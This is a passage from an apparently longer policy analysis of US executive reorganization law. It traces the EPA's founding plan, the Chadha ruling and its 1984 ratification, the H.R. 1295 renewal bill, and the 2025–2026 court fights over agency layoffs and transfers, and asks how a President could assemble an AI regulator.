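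A founding statute could also have covered problems that no existing law mentioned. Without one, the EPA has to find authority for each new problem in a statute that Congress wrote for something else. It has spent years in disputes over whether the Clean Air Act lets it regulate greenhouse gases. In 2024 the Supreme Court made such disputes riskier for every agency by ruling that courts should decide the best meaning of an unclear law, without deferring to the agency's reasonable interpretation. The Congressional Research Service expects this to raise questions about EPA programs that rest on general provisions. A broad mission statement would help only a little, because Congress would still have to say what the agency could require and of whom.

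J. Clarence Davies, a political scientist, had helped the Ash Council design the EPA. In 1988, at a research group called the Conservation Foundation, he drafted a single law to combine the main pollution statutes, but Congress did not adopt it.

### Attempts to make the EPA a department

Congress has more often considered a different kind of founding law, one that would turn the EPA into a Department of Environmental Protection. Members introduced at least 22 such bills between 1987 and 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service, but none became law. The agency's head would have become a Secretary with a firmer place in the Cabinet, but the new title would not by itself have added any power over polluters.

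In 1993 the Senate passed a bill to make the EPA a department, but in February 1994 the House refused to begin debate on its own version. House leaders had blocked an amendment that would have required the department to compare risks and weigh costs when it issued rules, and the amendment's supporters helped defeat the terms of debate. The bill to change the agency's status had turned into a fight over how strictly it should regulate, and the EPA's supporters had reason to wonder whether a founding law was worth the risk of such a fight.

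The lack of a founding statute may even have protected the EPA. A single statute would give opponents one target, and an amendment to its central test could weaken every program at once. With separate laws, opponents have to win the argument again for air, water, pesticides and waste, usually before different committees. Abolishing the agency, as at least one bill, introduced in 2017, would have done, would also be complicated. More than a dozen laws give duties to the EPA or its Administrator, and Congress would have to repeal or reassign those duties. The reorganization plan has also had the force of an ordinary statute since Congress ratified it in 1984.

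This protection covers the EPA's legal duties better than its ability to perform them. The restructuring that began in 2025 eliminated the agency's research office, but the pollution laws that depend on the office's research remain in force.

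## How reorganization authority lapsed and what a renewal would allow

Congress ratified the EPA's founding plan in 1984 because of a Supreme Court ruling about deportation. *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a law that let the Attorney General suspend an immigrant's deportation but let either chamber of Congress reverse the suspension. The House had done so for six people, including Chadha.

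The Court held that the House had acted unconstitutionally. Its vote had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, and the Constitution lets Congress do that only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President to sign or veto. The ruling ended the legislative veto. Justice Byron White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 statutes that contained one, and the 1949 Act that Nixon had used also let a single chamber block a plan. The reorganization acts of 1939 and 1945 had required both chambers to vote against a plan, but their vetoes were probably unconstitutional too, because the vote did not go to the President.

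### Why a veto that nobody used still mattered

The ruling could have invalidated the EPA's plan, even though neither chamber had vetoed it. When a court strikes down one part of a statute, it has to decide whether the rest can stand alone, a question lawyers call severability. The usual test is whether Congress would have passed the rest without the invalid part. If Congress would not have let Presidents move functions without keeping a veto for itself, then the whole reorganization statute was void, and so were the plans Presidents had made under it.

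Each function would then have gone back to the officer who held it before the plan. The EPA was less exposed than it would have been in 1971, because Congress had since passed many laws that gave functions directly to the Administrator. But only the plan had created the office of Administrator, and some functions still depended on the plan, probably including setting radiation standards, which came from the Atomic Energy Commission. A company sued by the EPA could have asked the court to dismiss the case on the ground that the agency had no authority to bring it.

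### The age discrimination cases

Companies were already making this argument against the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. Congress had assigned enforcement of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 to the Secretary of Labor. President Jimmy Carter used a reorganization plan to transfer enforcement to the EEOC in 1978. The House rejected a resolution against the plan by 356 votes to 39, and the Senate indefinitely postponed its own resolution.

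The EEOC sued the broadcaster CBS for age discrimination in May 1981. In September 1983, a few months after *Chadha*, CBS asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 28 August 1984 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that the EEOC lacked authority to bring it. Pratt (1984), in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. CBS, Inc.*, found strong evidence that Congress would not have passed the Reorganization Act of 1977 without the legislative veto. Carter had wanted the veto, while Jack Brooks, chair of the House Committee on Government Operations, had wanted both chambers to approve each plan. As a compromise, the Act kept the veto but made it easier for opponents to get a vote.

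Congress also knew that the courts might find the bill unconstitutional. Philip Kurland, a law professor, testified in 1977 that it would "stand the Constitution on its head" by letting the President write laws and Congress veto them. Representative Robert Drinan warned that the bill deliberately had no clause to save the rest of the Act if a court struck down the veto. The House committee judged the risk "worth taking" and recommended the bill.

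As a fallback, the EEOC argued that Congress had approved the transfer by continuing to fund the agency's enforcement of the age discrimination law. Pratt rejected this too, because members voting on a long spending bill can assume that the programs in it are lawful. To ratify an unauthorized transfer, Congress had to recognize the problem and approve the transfer in clear terms. The court delayed the effect of its judgment so that Congress could do so. At the time, the EEOC had 111 age discrimination cases pending and another 69 under an equal pay law whose enforcement the same plan had transferred.

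A week later, a different appeals court upheld the same transfer. The EEOC had been investigating Muller Optical, a Tennessee company, after a dismissed employee complained of age discrimination, and the company sued when the EEOC subpoenaed its president. In *Muller Optical Company v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (Joiner, 1984), the court reasoned that *Chadha* forbade Congress to use a legislative veto, and Congress had not used this one. Because the President and Congress had agreed on the transfer, the court saw no constitutional conflict to settle and no need to decide whether the rest of the Act could survive without the veto.

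Joiner's ruling produced the more sensible result, since the House had supported the transfer by a huge margin. But Joiner did not answer Pratt's main point, which was that Carter's power to move the function came from the 1977 Act, so if that Act was void, it did not matter that nobody had used the veto. A third appeals court had also upheld the transfer that year because it found the veto severable from the rest of the Act. The Supreme Court had dismissed an appeal in a similar case for lack of jurisdiction, so employers in different parts of the country faced different rules.

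None of these rulings was about the EPA. A court ruling on the EPA would have had to examine what Congress intended in 1949, and the pollution laws passed since 1970 were better evidence that Congress approved of the agency than a few lines in a spending bill. Still, Presidents had put ten plans into effect under the 1977 Act alone and many more under the earlier acts, and lawyers could have spent years challenging them one at a time.

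### Congress ratifies the old plans

On 1 October 1984, the House passed a bill to ratify all the plans. The Senate passed it three days later, and President Ronald Reagan signed it on 19 October, less than two months after the *CBS* decision. *Public Law 98-532* (1984) has two sections. The first "ratifies and affirms as law" every reorganization plan that the government had implemented under the current statute or any earlier one. The second treats everything officials had done under those plans as done under a reorganization expressly approved by an act of Congress.

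This was the clear approval Pratt had asked for, and it protected both past and future enforcement. It also removed the main legal difference between the EPA and an agency that Congress founds by statute, although the ratified plan still contained no mission or new powers. The law did not cover plans that a later President might send.

### The 1984 terms

The authority to send new plans had already run out. The 1977 Act had granted it for three years, and *Public Law 96-230* (1980) extended it by one more, to April 1981. Carter sent the last plan in 1980. Congress revived the authority in the *Reorganization Act Amendments of 1984* (1984), which Reagan signed on 8 November. These amendments, together with the parts of the *Reorganization Act of 1977* (1977) that they left in place, set out the procedure that is still in the U.S. Code:

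1. The President sends the plan to both chambers while they are in session, with a detailed account of how and when the government would carry it out.
2. In each chamber, the chairman of the responsible committee, or a member the chairman chooses, introduces a joint resolution approving the plan.
3. The President can amend the plan for 60 days, unless a committee reports the resolution first.
4. A committee that has not reported the resolution after 75 days loses control of it automatically.
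5. Any member can then move to take up the resolution. Members can't debate that motion. If it passes, they have at most ten hours to debate the resolution and can't amend it.
6. The plan takes effect if both chambers pass the resolution within 90 days and the President signs it.

If either chamber fails to act in time, the law treats this as disapproval. Nixon needed Congress only to do nothing, but a President using the 1984 terms would need a majority in both chambers to vote for the plan. The Congressional Research Service describes the change as a response to *Chadha*, but draft testimony from Reagan's budget office, held by the Reagan Library, shows that the bill already required a joint resolution of approval in April 1983, two months before the ruling. Brooks had proposed much the same rule in 1977.

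The fast track still helped a President because a hostile committee could not block a plan, although it could hold the resolution for 75 of the 90 days and leave both chambers about two weeks to vote. The President could also negotiate with members and change the plan in response, which Nixon could not do in 1970.

The 1984 amendments also barred plans from renaming a department or creating a new agency outside an existing department or independent agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress added the ban on renaming because the Carter administration had tried to create a Department of Natural Resources by renaming the Interior Department and moving the Forest Service and NOAA into it. Carter's officials had openly said they could not get the new department through Congress through the normal legislative process.

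Reagan never had a chance to use the revived authority, although it was in force for 53 days. He could send a plan only while both chambers were in session, and the law required him to send it by 31 December 1984. The Senate passed the bill on 11 October, adjourned for the year the next day, and did not meet again until 3 January 1985.

### Whether silence could mean consent again

After *Chadha*, one chamber can no longer block a President's plan by itself, but Congress could still pass a law under which a plan takes effect unless both chambers pass a joint resolution against it. The President would presumably veto that resolution, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a plan. This would give a President more power than Nixon had, since in 1970 a majority of either chamber could block a plan.

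The Congressional Research Service notes a possible objection that Congress would be unconstitutionally giving away its power to make laws. Courts rejected this objection to earlier reorganization statutes in two cases in the 1930s and one in 1984, but those cases involved moving existing functions. The 1984 court relied partly on the President's inability to create or abolish substantive powers. A default rule limited to transfers would therefore have a better chance in court than one that also let the President abolish programs. The harder problem is political, because few members of Congress would accept needing a two-thirds majority to stop a reorganization they opposed.

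### Failed renewals

Presidents and members of Congress have tried several times to revive the authority, but no renewal has become law. In 1985, Ronald Reagan asked for the authority to run through the end of 1988, but his request got no further than a Senate hearing. George W. Bush asked for permanent authority in 2002. In 2004, the House passed a version limited to intelligence agencies, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. Barack Obama asked in 2012 so that he could merge six business and trade agencies, and promised to use the authority only for plans that saved money or reduced the number of agencies. The senior Republican on the Senate committee objected that Congress had recently reorganized the intelligence agencies and created the Department of Homeland Security through ordinary legislation, and neither chamber voted on the proposal. In 2018, during Donald Trump's first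 term, a Senate committee approved a renewal with support from both parties, but the full Senate never took it up.

Congress has also reopened the procedure for a single subject. In 1995, after the deadline had expired, it let President Bill Clinton send a plan for the Transportation Department's surface transportation work, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Limitation on powers* (2021). That could be a model for authority limited to AI, since members of Congress would know which agencies they were putting at risk.

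### H.R. 1295 and its Senate companion

The latest attempt is the Reorganizing Government Act of 2025 (H.R. 1295). James Comer of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, introduced it on 13 February 2025. His committee approved an amended version on 25 March by 23 votes to 20, along party lines according to the news site MeriTalk. The committee formally reported the bill to the House on 27 January 2026, which placed it on the list of bills awaiting floor action.

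Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the companion bill, S. 583, on the same day Comer introduced his. The Congressional Research Service calls it S. 538 in some places, but the official text of *S. 583* (2025) and its GovInfo record, which links it to H.R. 1295, show that S. 583 is correct.

Neither bill seems to have moved since January 2026. In June the tracking site wtfvote.us still showed the House bill's placement on that list as its latest action, and in July LegiScan's *Bill Texts* still showed the Senate bill in committee. Both would allow a President to send plans only until 31 December 2026, so a bill passed in early December would give the President less than four weeks to use it. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. A serious attempt at renewal would therefore need a new bill with a later date.

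H.R. 1295 is still worth examining, because a new bill would probably start from its text. The *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025* (2025) keeps the 1984 approval procedure but changes the purposes and contents of a plan. It would:

- add reducing the number of federal employees, cutting regulations and ending operations "that do not serve the public interest" to the purposes of reorganization
- let a plan abolish enforcement functions and statutory programs, which Congress has protected since 1977
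- remove the rule that stops a plan from abolishing, merging or renaming Cabinet departments, or from abolishing or merging independent regulatory agencies
- forbid a plan to create a net increase in federal workers or spending

The sponsors intend the bill mainly for cutting government. A summary from Senator Mike Lee's office describes it as a way to "permanently downsize the federal government" and says a plan could, for example, abolish the FACE Act, which protects access to abortion clinics.

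House Oversight Democrats' *FACTS on Republicans' "Dismantling Government Act" (H.R. 1295)* calls the power "unprecedented." That is accurate for abolishing whole departments, which every earlier reorganization statute had ruled out, but less so for abolishing programs, because Presidents could propose to abolish functions by plan for more than thirty years before 1977. The fact sheet also calls the power "unilateral," although both chambers would have to approve each plan.

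### Would the bill allow a new agency?

The Democrats' fact sheet and Lee's summary both mention that a President created the EPA with this authority. But H.R. 1295 appears to keep the 1984 rule that would have prevented Nixon from doing so.

Under current law, paragraph 1 of section 905(a) bars a reorganization plan from creating a new executive department, meaning a Cabinet department. Paragraph 5 bars a plan from creating a new "agency" outside the existing departments and independent agencies. H.R. 1295 would delete the first rule and replace the word "agency" in the second with "executive department." The bill defines that term to include every department, agency and independent establishment, as well as individual offices and officers.

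Under that definition, the remaining rule would prevent a plan from creating either an independent agency like the EPA or a new Cabinet department, because neither would be part of an existing organization. But the Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing new Cabinet departments, apparently because the bill deletes paragraph 1. Lee's office also says the bill would permit "department-level changes," though this could mean only abolishing or merging departments.

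One way to reconcile the two provisions is to assume the drafters meant to allow new departments and overlooked the effect of their own definition. But a court or presiding officer who accepted this reading would have to ignore plain wording. The reading would also let a President propose a new Cabinet department but not a smaller independent agency, which would be odd.

The broad definition of "executive department," which covers independent agencies, fits the remaining rule better than the term's usual meaning, which does not. Under the usual meaning, the rule would forbid a new Cabinet department unless it was part of an existing department or independent agency, which makes little sense because a Cabinet department is not part of anything else.

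Earlier bills also support the stricter reading. The renewals proposed in 2012 and 2018 would have removed the bar on new free-standing agencies, so the drafters of H.R. 1295 had models for removing it but did not follow them. The bill most likely would not let a President create an agency like the EPA, and its wording on new Cabinet departments is too confused to rely on.

The bill keeps the other important limit, that a plan cannot authorize a function "not expressly authorized by law" when the President sends it. It again replaces "agency" with the broader term.

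### Nixon's plan under three sets of rules

The table tests the plan that Nixon sent in July 1970 against the rules he used, the 1984 terms and H.R. 1295.

| Part of the test | 1970 rules | 1984 rules | H.R. 1295 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Took effect unless one chamber voted against it within 60 days | Both chambers must pass a resolution within 90 days, and the President must sign it | Same as 1984 |
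| A new agency outside the departments | Allowed | Barred | Probably barred |
| Moving existing pollution functions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Adding functions no law had authorized | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Taking radiation standards from the Atomic Energy Commission | Allowed | Allowed, because the commission kept its other functions | Allowed |
| Seven additional positions | Allowed | Allowed | Barred unless the plan made equal cuts |
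| Last date for sending a plan | 31 March 1971 | 31 December 1984 | 31 December 2026 |
| Result for the plan as Nixon wrote it | Took effect | Would not qualify | Would probably not qualify |

Nixon could have met the 1984 rules by putting the pollution programs into a new unit of Interior or HEW, but the Ash Council had rejected both options. The rules therefore allow a president to merge the programs, as the council wanted, but not to separate them from existing departments, which it considered just as important.

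A President might try to avoid the bar on creating new agencies by repurposing an existing one. A plan can rename an agency that it reorganizes, so it could move a small independent agency's functions elsewhere, move AI functions in and rename the agency. But the statute also forbids a plan to "have the effect" of creating a new agency, and opponents would have a good case that this one did. The closest precedent is Carter's attempt to create a department by renaming Interior, and Congress responded by tightening the rules.

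These limits might no longer matter once Congress had approved a plan, because a joint resolution signed by the President is a law, and a later law can override an earlier one. They would probably matter most before the vote, when opponents could argue that an improper plan did not qualify for the fast track. Under the statute, either chamber can change the fast-track procedure at any time, as it can any of its other rules.

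Nixon's plan would have narrowly exceeded the limit on growth because it added seven positions. He could have met the limit by cutting seven jobs elsewhere in the plan. A regulator that needed to hire many new specialists would have much more trouble. The Congressional Research Service points out that H.R. 1295 does not specify how to measure an increase or who would decide whether a plan had caused one. The President could claim that a plan saved money while the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, predicted the opposite. The limit does not stop Congress from funding more staff later, as Congress did at the EPA.

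### The filibuster

The main advantage of a plan in 1970 was that Congress did not have to vote for it, while in the debate over H.R. 1295 it is that a plan would avoid the filibuster. Senators can normally block a bill unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate. Because of the ten-hour limit on debate, a plan would need only a simple majority.

Both parties describe avoiding the filibuster as the main point of the bill. Lee's office says in its summary that the authority is the most effective way to shrink the government because plans "circumvent the filibuster." Gerald Connolly of Virginia, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, called the plans "filibuster-proof." In his opening statement on the day of the committee vote, Connolly (2025) said that Congress would never approve the planned cuts "through regular order."

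Supporters overstate the procedure when they say it guarantees a vote. When the sponsors announced the bill in February 2025, the Office of Senator Mike Lee said that it "ensures" an up-or-down vote, and MeriTalk reported that Congress would have to vote within 90 days. The procedure keeps a minority from blocking a plan and lets any member ask the chamber to take up a resolution, but a majority can refuse, and the plan then fails.

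The renewal itself has no such protection. As MeriTalk noted, H.R. 1295 would need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats when Comer and Lee introduced the bills. At least seven senators from the other party would have had to give up their power to block later plans without knowing what those plans would contain. Under H.R. 1295, the plans could abolish programs those senators support.

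The 2018 bill shows what the minority party might want in return for renewing the authority. Minority members of the Senate committee won an amendment under which a plan would need three-fifths of the Senate unless at least five senators from each party sponsored it. The amendment may have helped the bill win support from both parties in committee, but it also removed most of a plan's advantage over an ordinary bill.

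A renewal limited to AI offices, with no power to abolish anything, would give the minority less to fear. But 60 senators willing to let a President assemble an AI regulator could also vote for a law creating one with new powers. The renewal would be the easier vote only if they agreed that the government needed such an agency but not yet on what it should be able to require.

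## What a President can rearrange without reorganization authority

No President has been able to submit a reorganization plan since 1984, but Presidents have other ways to rearrange the government. They can move some powers themselves, direct department heads to reorganize their own offices, have one agency hire another, set up councils and issue executive orders. The Trump administration has used most of these tools since 2025, and the resulting lawsuits are the best recent evidence of the tools' legal limits.

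### Powers that Congress gave the President

Congress gives some functions to the President instead of to a department. Section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code lets the President delegate such a function to the head of a department or agency, or to another official whose appointment requires the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Presidents have sometimes delegated those powers to the Secretary of the Treasury.

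The President must put a redelegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, and remains responsible for what the official does. A later President can revoke the redelegation at any time and choose a different official.

Redelegating a function is the nearest thing to a reorganization plan that a President still has, because it can move the function from one department to another without a vote in Congress. But it works only for functions that belong to the President, so Nixon could not have used it for pesticide registration, which Congress had given to the Secretary of Agriculture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization* (2017), the administration also can't shift funds between budget accounts to follow a redelegated function unless Congress has allowed the transfer.

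### What department heads can do

A department head has more freedom, but only inside the department. Section 301 of title 5, often called the housekeeping statute, lets department heads make rules for distributing work within their departments. Since the 1950s, most of a department's functions have belonged to its head, who can delegate them to subordinates. At the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, this arrangement comes from one of Truman's reorganization plans.

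An office created this way can have real authority. The Secretary of Labor set up an Administrative Review Board that no statute mentioned and let it make final decisions in whistleblower cases. A federal appeals court upheld the arrangement. In 1982 the Secretary of the Interior needed no new law to create the Minerals Management Service, which leased and regulated offshore oil and gas. A later Secretary needed none to divide its work among three new units after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010.

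Courts strictly enforce statutes that specify who may receive a power. One statute let the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General he chose for the purpose, apply for wiretaps. When an Attorney General gave the job to his executive assistant instead, the Supreme Court ruled that defendants could have the resulting evidence excluded. In another case, an appeals court ruled that a law letting the Secretary of Transportation delegate certain duties to the Coast Guard did not let him give them to a different unit. A company facing an order from an AI office would look for a similar mistake in how the office received its powers.

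### Agreements, councils and executive orders

Under the Economy Act, an agency can pay another agency for goods or services if the other agency can supply them, the arrangement is in the government's interest, and a private company could not provide them as cheaply or conveniently. An agency with legal power over AI developers could pay for another agency's engineers to test the developers' models. The first agency would still have to make the legal decisions, because the agreement would not transfer its statutory function. The Congressional Research Service cautions that Congress might need to authorize or fund an agreement that shifts major responsibilities for a statutory function.

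Agencies also sign memoranda of understanding, which can divide up overlapping work or set rules for sharing information, often without any payment.

A coordinating council brings agencies together without transferring functions between them. The Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee, which Congress created in 1992 and the Secretary of Commerce chairs, has grown from 12 agencies to more than 20. Such a council can publish a common strategy and settle misunderstandings, but it often has no control over its members' budgets. It may accomplish little when its members disagree, as the Federal Radiation Council's deadlock over uranium mining showed.

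An executive order can start any of these arrangements and can also set up a small office. In 2010, for example, President Obama created an office in the Education Department to support historically Black colleges, and the department had to supply the staff. The Supreme Court held in 1952 that a President's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. An order telling the FTC's staff and the Commerce Department to cooperate on AI would therefore give neither of them new power over developers.

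### The three limits

All five tools have the same three limits. The first applies to **functions that a statute assigns to a named officer**. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch generally treats as binding, has concluded that a President needs an act of Congress to transfer a bureau's statutory duties from one Cabinet department to another. This conclusion carries more weight than a critic's would, because the office advises Presidents, who would benefit from the opposite answer.

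Conditions that Congress often attaches to spending laws can limit even a reorganization inside one department. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2017 example that barred certain agencies from shifting funds in a way that "creates or reorganizes offices, programs, or activities" without advance approval from both appropriations committees. Under a condition like this, a Secretary with the legal authority to set up an AI office might still be unable to fund it.

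The greatest obstacle to copying the EPA is that some offices can be established only by law. An executive order can create a White House adviser or a director inside a department, but not a post like the EPA Administrator's, whose holder exercises functions transferred from other officers. The limit also applies to closing offices. In 1973 Nixon tried to shut down the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency that Congress had established and funded. A federal court stopped him because no law allowed the agency's director to end it or its programs early.

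### The 2025 order to shrink the government

On 11 February 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14210, directing agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs and to report whether any of their parts should be eliminated or consolidated. The White House budget office and the federal personnel office then sent a memo requiring each agency to submit a plan to them for approval. By mid-May about 40 rounds of layoffs were under way at 17 agencies.

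Unions, nonprofit groups and local governments sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they challenged the order, the memo and the agencies' plans. On 22 May Judge Susan Illston blocked the layoffs and reorganizations at most large agencies, including the EPA. She ruled that "a President may not initiate large-scale executive branch reorganization without partnering with Congress," as quoted by Agri-Pulse.

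The government replied that it was making ordinary staffing decisions. Solicitor General John Sauer told the Supreme Court that the executive branch had "unquestioned legal authority to plan and carry out" layoffs, as quoted by the legal commentary site CAFE. The government also argued that employees had to take their complaints to the boards that handle federal personnel disputes.

In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2025), two of three Ninth Circuit judges rejected these arguments. They reasoned that laws allowing agencies to lay off staff did not allow the President to direct layoffs across the government. They also thought the order amounted to a reorganization, and pointed out that Trump had asked Congress for reorganization authority in 2018 and not received it. The third judge proposed a narrower test of whether the layoffs would in effect eliminate agencies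 that Congress had created or keep them from performing their legal duties. The majority said the government had not shown it could pass that test either.

On 8 July 2025, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, the Supreme Court let the administration go ahead while the appeal continued. The Court concluded that the executive order and the memo were probably lawful, but took no position on whether any agency's plan was. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result because Trump had told agencies to make plans "consistent with applicable law," and the district court could still examine each plan.

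Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the Court had ignored Illston's findings about what was happening inside the agencies. She also noted that both sides agreed the President could not lawfully restructure the government unilaterally, writing that "no one argues that it is lawful for him to do so." They disagreed about whether he was doing it. The case therefore gives a President more room to cut staff and order planning, but almost no support for moving one agency's powers to another.

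The lawsuit continues in the district court, where the remaining dispute is over the plans themselves, according to *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, a page by NRDC, one of the environmental groups that sued. In July 2026 the challengers tried to add the Agriculture Department's reorganization to the case. FedManager's *USDA Reorganization Can Move Forward After Judge Rejects Challenge* reports that Illston refused because it would bring different facts and legal questions into an already complicated case, and that she did not decide whether the reorganization was lawful.

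### A department stopped by its spending laws

The unions brought a separate case against the Agriculture Department and won an initial ruling. The department had announced in 2025 that it would move thousands of employees out of Washington. In March 2026 it added plans to move the Forest Service's headquarters to Salt Lake City and close all nine of the service's regional offices and 23 research facilities. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said the plan involved no formal layoffs, but the department projected in its own documents that the approach would cut its workforce by 23 percent (Gardner, 2026, *Judge Stops USDA's Radical Restructuring, For Now*).

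A Secretary can normally rearrange a department's offices, so the challengers to the USDA relocations relied on a condition in a 2026 spending law, which barred the department from reorganizing without approval from the House and Senate appropriations committees. *Judge extends temporary pause in USDA relocations as he considers indefinite freeze* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, called that condition "significant" at a September hearing.

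On 13 October Chhabria barred the department from closing Forest Service offices or moving employees beyond commuting distance. He found that the department "has almost certainly been violating" two spending provisions, as quoted in *Federal Judge Freezes Forest Service Dismantling* (Pattiz, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the reorganization. Law360's *Unions, Nonprofits Get USDA Reorganization Plan Blocked* explains that the spending laws prohibited "reprogramming," or shifting money from one use to another, and that the reorganization probably qualified.

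According to Pattiz, the department's general counsel had advised it to treat the provisions as unconstitutional and proceed. That advice probably rests on *Chadha*. If one chamber of Congress can't block executive action by voting against it, two committees presumably can't either. But Congress can refuse to fund a reorganization, so a court that struck down the committees' power to approve one would still have to decide whether the spending ban survived. The same severability problem once threatened the EPA's founding plan.

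The ruling is temporary but lasts at least until 11 December 2026, according to Goodlede's *Judge Stops USDA's Radical Restructuring, For Now*, a summary of Gardner's article. Heckman's *USDA, undeterred by judge's stay, moves 'full-bore ahead' with reorganization steps* (2026) reported in October that the department had continued with steps the judge did not expressly forbid. In early November Chhabria refused to lift the restrictions (Heckman, 2026, *USDA's request to lift stay on employee relocations denied by federal judge*).

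### The Education Department and its agreements

In March 2025 the Education Department announced layoffs that, together with resignations, would cut its staff roughly in half. Trump then ordered the Secretary, Linda McMahon, to prepare to close the department as far as the law allowed. States, school districts and unions sued. On 22 May, the same day Illston issued her injunction, a federal judge in Massachusetts found that the cuts would leave the department unable to do what Congress required of it. He ordered the department to reinstate the employees and barred it from moving its student loan and special education work to other agencies. An appeals court refused to suspend his order.

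The government again said it was managing its staff, and acknowledged that only Congress could abolish the department. On 14 July the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order in *McMahon v. New York* while the appeal continued. The majority gave no reasons, and three justices dissented. The decision allowed the layoffs to proceed without settling whether they were legal or whether the department could transfer its programs.

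The department then moved much of its work to other departments through interagency agreements. It had already agreed that the Labor Department would help run adult and career education. In November 2025 it announced six more agreements with Labor, the Interior, Health and Human Services, and State. Under one, Labor would help administer the main federal grants to schools with many poor children.

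The Education Department says it keeps its legal responsibilities and oversees the other agencies' work, which is how an interagency agreement is supposed to work. Opponents answer that when other departments run most of the programs, Education has effectively transferred its functions. Their argument is stronger if Education merely approves decisions that Labor has already made, but if Education officials still decide who gets grants and on what terms, the arrangement looks much more like ordinary contracting.

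An AI regulator built from such agreements would have the same weakness. Its specialists could work together, but the officers named by Congress would still have to make the decisions, and a company could challenge any order those officers had signed without deciding the matter themselves.

### The closing of USAID

The U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) seemed easier to reorganize. President Kennedy had created it by executive order in 1961, and the main foreign aid law gave most of its powers to the President. A later President could therefore redelegate many of those powers to the State Department.

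USAID itself was different because Congress had recognized it in law in 1998. The same legislation gave the President 60 days to submit a plan for reorganizing several foreign affairs agencies. The Congressional Research Service cites this as an example of reorganization authority limited to one subject. President Clinton kept USAID as a separate agency, and the authority expired.

In February 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also USAID's acting head, told Congress that he was considering reorganizing the agency. Challengers argued in court that only Congress could close an agency it had established. The government relied on the President's control of foreign policy and on officials' authority to manage staff and contracts. In March a federal judge in Maryland found that the closure probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. By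 1 July the State Department had taken over the remaining aid programs. Most of USAID's staff were gone before the courts could reach a final decision.

USAID's closure shows that a President can end programs immediately by dismissing employees and cancelling contracts, and can empty an agency before courts decide whether the law permits it. This is of little use for building a regulator, because a rule for AI developers works only if courts are willing to enforce it.

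### The EPA reorganizes itself

The EPA's recent changes show how much a single administrator can do within one agency. The Congressional Research Service lists a series of announcements:

- **March 2025:** The EPA said it would end its environmental justice and diversity programs. It then closed its Office of Environmental Justice and External Civil Rights, which the Biden administration had created in 2022.
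- **May 2025:** It announced that scientists would move from the research office to offices that write regulations, and that a new science office would report to the Administrator.
- **July 2025:** It announced layoffs in the research office and a new office that combined administrative work.
- **September 2025:** Administrator Lee Zeldin sent staff a memo announcing a reorganization of the whole agency.
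- **February 2026:** It told Congress that the research office would close in March. About 100 remaining employees went to the air, land and water offices.

The EPA's staff fell from 16,155 to 12,448 during 2025. The agency says the new structure fits its legal duties better and will save money. Its inspector general reported expected savings of $748.8 million but gave no time period. Critics in Congress doubt that the agency can still do the scientific work its laws require. A Senate committee said in a report that its members were "appalled" by the plan to close the research office. The Environmental Council of the States, which represents state regulators, said states were not equipped to do that research.

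The EPA's discretion to reorganize itself comes partly from Nixon's plan, which lets the Administrator reassign functions only within the agency. This rule helped Ruckelshaus combine programs, and it now helps an Administrator break up an office without asking Congress to change the pollution laws. Some of the recent changes may still be illegal, for example if a law requires a program that the agency no longer has the staff to run.

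EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin could not have sent the agency's pesticide powers back to the Agriculture Department. The division of powers between the EPA and other agencies has the force of law, but the Administrator decides most of the EPA's internal structure.

### What a President could build today

As of December 2026, a President could use the tools in this table to set up an AI office inside an existing department or in the White House, but could not lawfully assemble a free-standing AI regulator from other agencies' powers. An executive order could announce such a regulator, but its director would have only the authority over developers that existing statutes allowed the director to receive.

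| Tool | What it could give an AI office | How a successor could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Redelegation by the President | Powers that Congress gave the President, if a qualifying official leads the office | Revoke the delegation in writing |
| Department head's order | Existing powers of that department | Issue a new order |
| Interagency agreement | Work by other agencies' specialists | End the agreement under its terms |
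| Coordinating council | Shared information and joint advice | Revoke the order that created it |
| Executive order | A small staff and instructions to other agencies | Revoke the order |

The office would be strongest in a department that already had useful powers over AI developers, because the Secretary could delegate those powers to it. If it sat in the White House, it might have more influence over other agencies, but it would usually have to persuade them to act. Where the law permits, the President could also appoint one person to lead two existing bodies, as Marco Rubio led the State Department and USAID. That person could use each body's powers under its own statutes without merging the two.

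Companies would also have an easier time challenging such an office than the challengers in 2025 did. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts have seldom ruled on reorganizations partly because few people can show the direct injury needed to sue. A developer fined or forbidden to release a model could easily show that injury, and could argue that the official who made the decision lacked authority. The Supreme Court's willingness to let layoffs continue would help the government little in that case.

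How long the office lasted would depend mostly on politics. The Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service to a different part of the department in 2003 and moved it back in 2005. The EPA's environmental justice office lasted about three years. The Minerals Management Service lasted 28 years, but Congress had recognized it with an appropriation soon after the Secretary of the Interior created it.

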